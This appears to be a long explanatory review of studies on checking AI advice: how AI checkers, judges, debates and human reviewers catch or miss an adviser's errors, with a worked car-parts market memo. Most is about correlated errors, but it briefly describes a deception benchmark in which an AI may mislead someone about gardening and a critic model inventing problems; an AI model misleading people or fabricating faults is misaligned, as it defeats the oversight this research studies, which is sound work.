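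Both studies used multiple-choice tests, and the models they evaluated date from early 2025 or earlier. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. When GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash checked factual statements, on all three datasets they agreed on wrong verdicts more often than chance would predict.

### Checking within and across model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the effect on checking. It tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and competition maths to general knowledge. Each model wrote answers, and the study compared how models judged their own answers, those of other models in their family (such as a smaller Llama model), and those of models in other families.

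Verifier gain is the precision of the accepted answers (the share that are right) minus the adviser's accuracy. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 63 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Precision is 63 ÷ 72, or 87.5%, so the gain is 17.5 percentage points. If the checker accepted 60% of the wrong answers instead, precision would be 77.8% and the gain would fall to 7.8 points.

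Verifier gain applies to a system that keeps asking the adviser for new answers until the checker accepts one. Lu and colleagues ran such a system for 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per question, and found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well. It is a better guide than the checker's accuracy, because a checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate when the adviser is right 90% of the time, yet has a gain of zero.

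Models gained the least from checking their own work, somewhat more from checking other models in their family, and the most from checking models from other families. This order was clearest in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two families with the most training in step-by-step reasoning. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that a checker accepted more of an adviser's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were worded more alike.

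Shared blind spots are one explanation. Another is that some models already check their work without being asked, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

Part of the difference in gain may also reflect which models were being checked, rather than how alike the adviser and checker were. When a strong model checks itself, the adviser is strong too, so its errors are subtle and there is little room for improvement. When it checks other families, many of the advisers are weaker and make more errors, and more obvious ones.

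A fairer test would use only wrong answers, hide which model wrote them, and adjust for how lenient each checker is and how convincing each adviser's errors are. *Verification Mirage* (2026) sets up such a test for questions about medical images. It cautions that if a model still favours its own errors, this could be because the style is familiar rather than because of a shared gap in knowledge.

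Gains were also larger on maths and logic problems than on questions of factual recall. A checker can test a Sudoku solution against the rules, but it can judge a remembered fact only if it has learned that fact. Much of the car-parts memo depends on factual recall. If neither model has learned how long European carmakers commit to their suppliers, checking from memory adds almost nothing, whichever model family the checker belongs to.

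### A second reviewer from another developer

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a firm that can afford two reviews should use the same model for both. The test used 30 pieces of work in Korean, consisting of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Claude reviewed them in new sessions, without seeing the conversation in which it had written them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models also reviewed them.

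| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once, GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude once, GPT-5.4 once (same 145 errors) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews. The last two rows leave out one piece of work because a GPT-5.4 session failed on it. In those rows, the mixed pair led two GPT-5.4 reviews by 4 points, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped either because it differs from Claude or because it is better at finding errors, and these results fit both explanations. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash also comes from a different developer, but it did no better than Claude. That suggests ability matters, though the evidence is limited because it comes from one weak reviewer.

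Separating the two explanations would require work written by GPT-5.4 as well as by Claude. If GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, it should find more errors than Claude in both models' work. If independence is the explanation, each model should review the other's work better than its own.

The two models' reviews were also far from independent. Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Two independent reviewers with those success rates would both have found about 24 errors and both have missed about 54, whereas Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65.

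The exact percentages may not be reliable, because an automated matcher scored the reviews and could give credit for naming the right line without identifying the fault. The headline pair was also among the best that Song could have formed from three runs of each model. Across all possible combinations, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. A more fundamental problem is that Claude inserted the errors on request. It might not make the same errors by accident, so the experiment may reveal little about the mistakes that Claude makes and then cannot detect.

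### What reduces shared errors

Choosing a checker from another developer is the easiest remedy to try, but estimates of how much it helps vary. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. As a rough illustration, if two checkers each missed 30% of errors, about 20% would get past both checkers if they were from the same family and 16% if they were from different families, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. Switching families would provide less than half the benefit of independence.

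The benefit of switching is less clear among leading models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but only Google had more than one judge, and the judges made few errors, which makes the estimates less certain. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that three leading models shared only 16% to 21% of their errors when applying checklists.

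Adding still more judges soon stops helping. A standard formula converts a panel into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

independent votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation)

The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar result for nine judges from seven model families, tested on whether one sentence follows from another. A firm may therefore get most of the available benefit from its second or third model family.

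A different model can help catch an adviser's errors even if it is no larger than the adviser. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested this by having one model read another's answer and measuring how improbable it found each word. The aim was to catch confident errors, which an adviser's own uncertainty cannot reveal. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the second model found a wrong answer more improbable than a right one 73% of the time. The adviser's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second model did not need to be much stronger than the adviser. It reads each answer only once, so the method could select answers for a fuller check using little compute. But the method was less useful on some trivia questions, where the adviser's uncertainty was already informative.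 None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

Outside checkers make some errors of their own. In Song's experiment, about 9% of the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Google models seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most often, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the work did not exist. A firm that checks recent market news with an older model could have the same problem.

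A fresh context is even easier to set up, since the same model reviews the work in a new session. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the identical error when it seems to come from someone else. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models were evidently able to fix many of these errors but did not.

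Song's results are less encouraging. On a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, Claude scored 28.6 out of 100 in a new session and 27.1 in the session where it had written the work. The difference was not significant, and Claude found largely the same errors either way. Asking for another review in the same session produced a lower score, 21.7. The two results are compatible because Song explicitly asked Claude to review the work in both sessions, whereas the word "Wait" prompts a model to start looking for errors. A new session can help a model that would not otherwise look, but won't give it knowledge it lacks.

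Tools and outside data can supply that knowledge. Han recommends them, along with other model families, to reduce the share of errors that repeated checking cannot catch. The argument is strong, although Han tested the theory only on simulated data. A spreadsheet does not make a language model's arithmetic mistakes, and a source document contains the real figure even if both models produce a wrong one. Lookups also allowed the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment to catch planted errors. If lookups exposed two-thirds of the shared errors in the opening example, the floor on leakage would fall from 3% to 1%.

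But outside data helps only if the adviser and the checker do not rely on the same faulty source. In the car-parts case, two models from rival developers could confirm the forecast of INR 43,500 crore in the market report and both be wrong because the report is wrong. The checker would need a second forecast that did not draw on the same data. Shared errors are probably worst for forecasts like this one, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors.

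The firm also cannot measure its own shared errors on such claims before 2031. It can run the two-check test on old memos with known mistakes, but this leaves out the mistakes nobody noticed. The correlation penalty in Catalini, Hui and Wu's economic model is therefore hard to estimate for this kind of advice.

Where people disagree about aims, two models can share a preference rather than an error. If both assume that a company should want market share, the checker will approve a memo that treats the 10% target as decisive, and that approval can't be marked wrong against an answer key. A model from a third developer may well make the same assumption, so the firm would have to ask the client about its aims.

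## Studies of people who check AI advice with AI help

A human reviewer may notice a mistake that the adviser and the checker share, but not if the reviewer accepts the checker's verdict without question. Average accuracy does not show which is happening. Suppose a reviewer working alone judges 70 of 100 claims correctly, and an AI assistant judges 80 correctly. Always copying the assistant would raise the reviewer's score to 80 but catch none of the assistant's 20 mistakes. Working alone, the reviewer would have judged about 14 of those 20 claims correctly, if the two made independent mistakes. The most informative experiments therefore report separately how people did when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

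### Help with checking facts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind at Google DeepMind, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People recruited online judged the accuracy of 1,918 single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, which high-quality raters had already labelled. The AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

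The assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals without help and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the vote was right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the assistant decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help, each with a separate group of about 70 people, and compared these groups with one that had no help. The table shows the main results for the 280 uncertain sentences.

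| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Significantly better than no help | Significantly worse than no help |
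| Overall verdict alone | Significantly better than no help | No significant change |
| Search results alone | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Verdicts with reasoning helped more when the assistant was right, but it was right on only about 60% of these sentences. A gain of 15 points on 60% of sentences adds 9 points to the average, and a loss of 22.5 points on the other 40% cancels it. If the assistant had been right on 88% of them, as it was overall, no loss on the rest could have cancelled the same gain. Verdicts are therefore least useful on the uncertain cases, which are the ones such a system sends to people.

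Evidence may have been safer because the quotations could be sound even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. For the car-parts memo, a checker that provides only evidence would show the reviewer the export-only note and some passages about carmakers' contracts, but not a verdict on the memo. It would help less with the size of the market in 2031, since a search can return only other forecasts.

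In a larger round with quoted evidence, majority votes were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because many participants could have had practice from earlier rounds and Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences. About six people rated each uncertain sentence, at roughly 15 ratings an hour, so each sentence took about 25 minutes of human time. The assistant decided the other 85% of sentences by itself, and about 8% of those verdicts were wrong.

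The benefit of the evidence did not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, individuals without help scored 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing people the full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. A firm that tests its checker on new reviewers could easily keep using it after it has started to make them less accurate.

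### More varied and harder questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether the approach works beyond the narrow task of fact-checking a sentence. They collected 1,886 questions from nine benchmarks, which covered graduate-level science, long texts, web research and spotting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 people without special expertise took part.

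The AI answered 68.9% of the main test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote among people. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even a system that always chose correctly between them would have scored only about 78%. The best real system scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was far too small to confirm. It used the AI's confidence to decide which questions to send to people, but that confidence was a poor predictor of whether the AI was right. On the deception questions, it predicted this no better than chance.

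Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on the 122 questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from people agreeing with the AI when it was right. The second answer was meant as an alternative, but people tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

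The 5.3 points might still be a real benefit that the study was too small to detect. But this figure matters most for leakage, because an adviser's correct answers do no harm if nobody checks them.

In the other kind of help, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and passed the rest to people. It then combined the answers into a final one. Splitting the work raised accuracy by 10 points on web research, 25 on long texts and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, and made no difference on deception. Each figure is based on few questions, since the 122 questions covered eight benchmarks. People also contributed little to the gain on long texts, because the AI referred only 0.5% of those subtasks to them.

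In an example of the failure on deception, GPT-5-mini was given a conversation in which an AI might be misleading someone about gardening. It split the conversation into questions about gardening, with none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. If reviewers divided up the car-parts memo, they might likewise confirm every sum and citation while nobody was assigned to check whether the adviser had overlooked a restriction in the client's files.

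People had strengths that better referral could use. In one of the deception benchmarks, they were good at recognising social manipulation, while the AI was better with technical threats. The participants were laypeople, and experts might have added much more on the science questions.

### Critiques and debates with human judges

A checker can also write a critique for the reviewer. OpenAI built CriticGPT in 2024 to write critiques that help people find bugs in AI-written code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention that CriticGPT made up more problems when its critiques were more thorough, a weakness that a human partner might offset.

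Letting people question the AI did not solve the problem either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, first alone and then after questioning an early OpenAI chatbot. The chatbot answered exactly three of the four correctly, and people knew that it was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by simply accepting the chatbot's answers.

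Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. They did better on the questions that the chatbot had answered wrongly, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Reading both sides made people less inclined to follow the chatbot in general, so they lost some of that gain on the questions it had answered correctly.

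In 72 conversations, someone reached the right answer although the chatbot had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of them, the chatbot simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, people got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to several questions, or both. These people were actually checking the chatbot's answers, and they had about seven minutes per question to do it.

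In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI models than after a session with a single AI consultant that argued for one side. A consultant that argued against a person's initial view reduced accuracy from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people with mainstream scientific views, it talked many out of correct answers, and accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

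*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar difference. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether an established market for supersonic aircraft existed in the 1970s. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. People chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single AI consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

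It is fairer to compare the final scores than the gains, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. A score of 57.6% is also far from reliable. Combining several people's votes raised it to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident people raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not help. When AI models from 2024 and 2025 judged the debates instead, the results were mixed, and some models became less accurate.

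In both of these trials, the consultant argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned, whether or not it was right. Most real advisers are right much more often, so deferring to them leads to fewer mistakes than these comparisons suggest. Recchia and colleagues designed their experiment with this in mind, and none of their groups did better than they would have by simply deferring. Debate also didn't help the fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study, who had to read twice as much text as with any other kind of help and may have ignored it.

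Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge does not. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which debate worked better than a single consultant when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. A director who has not opened the client's spreadsheet is in a position similar to the judge's, because an opposing model could quote the export-only note. It is less clear what the opposing model could quote in a dispute about whether the 10% target matters.

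### Why people accept wrong answers

Researchers use "overreliance" to mean accepting an AI's wrong answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on overreliance in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and distinguished between whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Nearly all of the experiments measured whether people acted on the answer. So if a new feature makes people accept fewer wrong answers, it is often unclear whether they checked more or just became more suspicious of everything.

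The review found that source citations tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. Explanations without sources can make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. General warnings that AI can make mistakes have weak and inconsistent effects. Warnings that describe where a particular system tends to fail look more promising, though there is less evidence for them. A reviewer would probably learn more from "this adviser often overlooks restrictions in client files" than from a standard disclaimer.

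People do not always check AI answers when they can. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited, but many accepted wrong answers. Some always checked and others never did, depending mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Participants were also more likely to agree with wrong answers when the chatbot had a warmer manner.

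People who consulted another AI were more accurate, while those who searched the web were not. This is weak evidence for using a second model, because people chose whether to consult one, and those who did may have differed in other ways. The researchers had also written the chatbot's wrong answers in advance, so there was no particular reason for another AI to make the same mistakes, as there might be if the chatbot had produced the errors itself.

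Experts can be too accepting as well. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right, so they often noticed a problem without acting on it.

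The forty-memo example assumed that the reviewer always judges a flagged memo correctly. If the reviewer overruled only 44% of the checker's false alarms, about three of the five sound memos it flags each day would go back for unnecessary changes. In a firm where someone also reads the memos that the checker passes, a similar tendency to trust the checker would be more dangerous for those memos.

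One remedy is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth was asked neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but only its difference from the what-if group was statistically significant. In one analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions questions reduced accuracy compared with no questions. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so asking reviewers which tool they prefer is not a reliable way for a firm to choose between them.

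### Time pressure and knowing when to stop

Most of these experiments paid people to check and gave them little else to do, whereas at work checking competes with other tasks. Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026), in *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, interviewed four people who had used AI at a 28-hour hackathon in September 2025, where teams built software to a deadline. No team had rules about checking AI output, but all four people said that they checked or edited it before use. One team also compared answers from two models.

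They described two obstacles, a lack of time and a lack of knowledge. A student who normally asked AI for small pieces of code, to be able to follow each one, had to accept larger pieces during the event because time was short. A software engineer working in data science often could not tell whether the AI was doing the right thing. More time would not have fixed that, but a checker that explained the mathematics might have helped.

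Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte conclude that checking appears to be among the steps most likely to be cut under time pressure. This is their inference, since none of the four interviewees said they had stopped checking. Interviews can reveal what gets in the way of checking and how people try to cope, but not how often teams skipped a check or how many errors got through as a result. The four interviewees, who volunteered from among 90 participants, also may not be typical. Measuring skipped checks and missed errors requires records of what people did, such as the logs of prompts and responses that Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte plan to collect next. Records can also be ambiguous, as when a code review ends in approval without comment.

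People can also misjudge their own performance. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, cites a randomised trial from 2025 in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster.

Feigh mainly argues that checking has no natural end. Someone who writes a memo can usually tell when it is good enough, but someone checking it does not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. If the reviewer finds an error, the correction needs checking too. A reviewer who finds nothing has little to show for the effort and may gradually become less careful. Feigh does not claim that checking always cancels out the time AI saves, and the article is an expert's argument from earlier research rather than a new experiment.

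Rare errors make this worse. Feigh compares checking to airport security, where screeners are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare. An adviser that makes fewer mistakes may leave its reviewer less able to spot the remaining ones. A checker could counteract this by raising the share of errors in what the reviewer sees, as in the forty-memo example, which gives the reviewer more reason to stay alert.

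A checker could also give the reviewer a stopping point, such as the end of a list of claims with the evidence for each. The list would have to include possible omissions, or the reviewer would finish it with the same false confidence as the people who answered questions about gardening. The rule for deciding whether a check is worth doing could in principle determine when to stop, but it requires an estimate of how many errors remain. A reviewer of the car-parts memo can finish checking the sums and citations in an afternoon, but could keep looking for evidence about the 2031 market until the firm has to decide.

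## Tests of AI judgement on forecasts, open-ended quality and contested values

When nobody yet knows the right answer, a checker can make its own forecast. The car-parts firm might ask three models whether the European market will reach INR 43,500 crore by 2031, and feel reassured if they agree. Their agreement is better evidence if the models forecast well and make different mistakes.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

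In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that were resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each model's probability, so a 70% forecast of an event that didn't happen has an error of +0.7. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula for independent votes, three forecasters with the models' average correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

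This calculation probably exaggerates the problem. Both models' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, which raises the correlation even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each pick numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions.

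The direction of the errors is more convincing evidence, because all three models overestimated the chance of "yes". They did so by 7 to 14 points on average, so averaging their forecasts would still leave a bias of 11 points. A human reviewer might not notice, because people can have the same bias. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 points, almost exactly as much as the models did, although there were only 16 questions.

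The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and AI forecasting has improved a great deal since then. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus tournament between professional forecasters and AI forecasting systems, called "bots". A score of 0 means the bot team did as well as the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
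| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similar result from the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI agents were statistically level with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

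Combining forecasts can help. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which twelve models together were about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people. But larger groups are not always better: in the summer 2026 tournament, the team of ten top bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Weak forecasters can make an average less accurate, and adding more of them does not cancel the errors they share. A firm would do better to combine forecasts from a few forecasters with good records, if it can identify them.

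### What a forecasting record can show

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On Spiro's questions, the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, and the Metaculus community scored 0.084.

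A single outcome is weak evidence of an adviser's accuracy, because even good 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten. Suppose that events an adviser gives a 70% chance happen only 60% of the time. A firm would need about 170 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If the adviser makes five such forecasts a week about the following week's sales, collecting those outcomes takes about eight months. Five-year forecasts made in 2026 would have no outcomes until 2031.

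Testing a new model on old questions is faster but less reliable, because the model may have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely cases of this, because all three models had been almost certain and right. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to "forget" later events does not solve the problem, because it still does not forecast like a model that never knew about them.

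A fair comparison also has to give both sides the same information. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), 15 models answered 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold using only what they had learned in training. The market's final prices reflected news up to the moment each answer became known, so the researchers also compared the models with market prices from around the time their training data ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the 15, had a Brier score of 0.273, which is worse than always answering 50%. A forecasting record therefore applies to the whole system, including its access to news, and a firm should not assume that the same model will do as well without that access.

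The test questions also have to resemble the firm's own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection that AI would match top human forecasters around late 2026, but leaves open whether good results on well-specified questions extend to vaguer, long-term ones. If an adviser wins forecasting tournaments where the questions have clear wording and fixed dates, that is weak evidence that it can predict an exporter's market share in five years.

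For the car-parts memo, the market report's publisher may have a more useful forecasting record than the adviser. If the publisher made forecasts in 2021 for 2026, a checker could now compare them with actual sales. However, a large error in the forecast market size might not matter. The memo's export sales of INR 3,050 crore are about 7% of the forecast market, so if they change in proportion to the market, the firm misses its 10% target whatever the market's size. The checker should therefore spend more effort on the market shares that the memo expects the firm to win.

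Records also leave out advice whose outcome nobody sees. Suppose an adviser writes 20 market-entry memos, 8 for entry and 12 against, and the firm follows them all. The firm learns how the 8 entries turned out but never whether it could have succeeded in the other 12 markets, so an adviser that says no too often could have an excellent record.

### Fast judges of open-ended quality

Qualities such as clarity or helpfulness can't be checked against a later outcome, so researchers test AI judges by comparing their verdicts with human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, did this for decision models, a new kind of scoring checker. A decision model reads a piece of work along with questions that each have a fixed set of permitted answers, such as ratings from 1 to 5, and returns a probability for each answer.

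One test compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The test required 5,003 judgements, each on one criterion for one piece of work, such as the grammar of an essay. Jev finished in 29 seconds for about 6 cents. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 30 to 220 times as long.

The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models. In 27 comparisons, Jev was significantly better in four and worse in four, while Decider was better in eight and worse in five. Many of the other comparisons were inconclusive, so they do not prove that the judges were equally good.

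Matching a language model can also be a low standard. The table shows how often judges' ratings were identical to the human labels on three of the nine sets of work.

| Judge | Learners' essays | Chatbot replies | Answers to readers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 13.4% | 48.6% | 68.7% |
| Decider | 47.1% | 63.1% | 69.5% |
| Best of the three language models | 29.8% | 54.6% | 71.6% |
| One human rater, compared with the others | 51.4% | – | 55.4% |
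| A rule that ignores the text | – | 60.0% | 68.1% |

For chatbot replies, always giving the same rating beat Jev and all three language models. For the readers' questions, no AI judge was significantly more accurate than a rule that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer.

The judges also tended to be wrong on the same cases. On all seven sets with graded scales, they agreed with each other more than with the human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated most of these errors.

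This limits how much a firm gains by combining the two kinds of judge. A firm could let the decision model settle the cases where it is confident and send the rest to a language model. That combination can be more accurate than the language model alone only if the decision model correctly settles some cases that the language model would get wrong. With the low-priced language models, no such combination beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. But on most of the sets, a combination could match the best language model for less than half the cost. Decision models can therefore help checking keep pace in cost and speed, but may do little to reduce leakage.

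### Why the judges make the same mistakes

One possible cause is that the written criteria leave out conventions that the human raters followed. Raters gave 36.3% of the essay ratings a 4 or 5, but neither Jev nor any of the three language models gave those scores more than 4.2% of the time. If raters understood a 4 to mean "good for a learner", any model that applied the written description literally would be too strict. The models may also have picked up similar tendencies in training, or may tend to avoid top marks. Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate these explanations. Decider's results make all of them harder to accept, because with one way of asking the question it was almost as accurate on the essays as a human rater.

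They suggest giving the same written criteria to untrained people. If those people made the same mistakes as the models, the criteria would probably be at fault. Another test would be to show the judges a sample essay for each rating. A firm could likewise give its checker example memos that directors had already accepted or rejected, with the directors' reasons.

Disagreement among the raters is another possible cause. On the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. The study's human label was the average rating, rounded to the nearest level. If one rater gives an essay a 3 and another gives it a 4, the average of 3.5 becomes 4, and a judge that answers 3 is counted as wrong even though one rater agreed with it.

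Nearly half of the essay labels were halfway cases like this. When halves were rounded up, Decider rated essays almost half a level too low on average, but this bias disappeared when they were rounded down. Some of the measured error therefore came from the rounding rule, but Decider also made ten confident errors on cases where all the raters agreed.

### When people disagree about aims

Averaging raters' judgements makes sense if they disagree because some were careless, but it is more misleading if they want different things. Suppose 60 of a firm's 100 shareholders would give up some profit for market share, and 40 would not. A checker that always sides with the majority would score 100% against the majority label, although 40 shareholders would reject its verdicts. The same verdicts might score zero with a different group of shareholders.

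Agreement with raters therefore measures how well a judge predicts the typical verdict of a particular group. AI judges can predict it better than the group's own members. On the answers to readers' questions, a single human rater matched the others 55.4% of the time, while the three language models matched the human label 65% to 72% of the time. An AI judge could help a firm predict how its directors will react to a memo, but its verdict would not show what the directors ought to want.

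Experts can disagree even when they share instructions. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions to accept or reject (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). An AI reviewer that perfectly imitated one committee would have been wrong about a quarter of the time by the other's standard.

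Checking whether advice follows a stated aim should therefore be separate from checking whether the aim is right. A checker can tell that the car-parts memo falls short of its stated aim, because the client asked for 10% of the market and the memo's figures add up to about 7%. It can also object if the adviser switches to another aim, such as profit, without telling the client.

Vague aims are harder to check against, but a checker can still narrow the question. If the client had asked only for "a strong position in Europe", one director might have meant 5% of the market and another 15%. The checker could explain that the answer is yes for any target up to about 7% and no for anything higher. The directors would then only need to decide whether 7% is enough.

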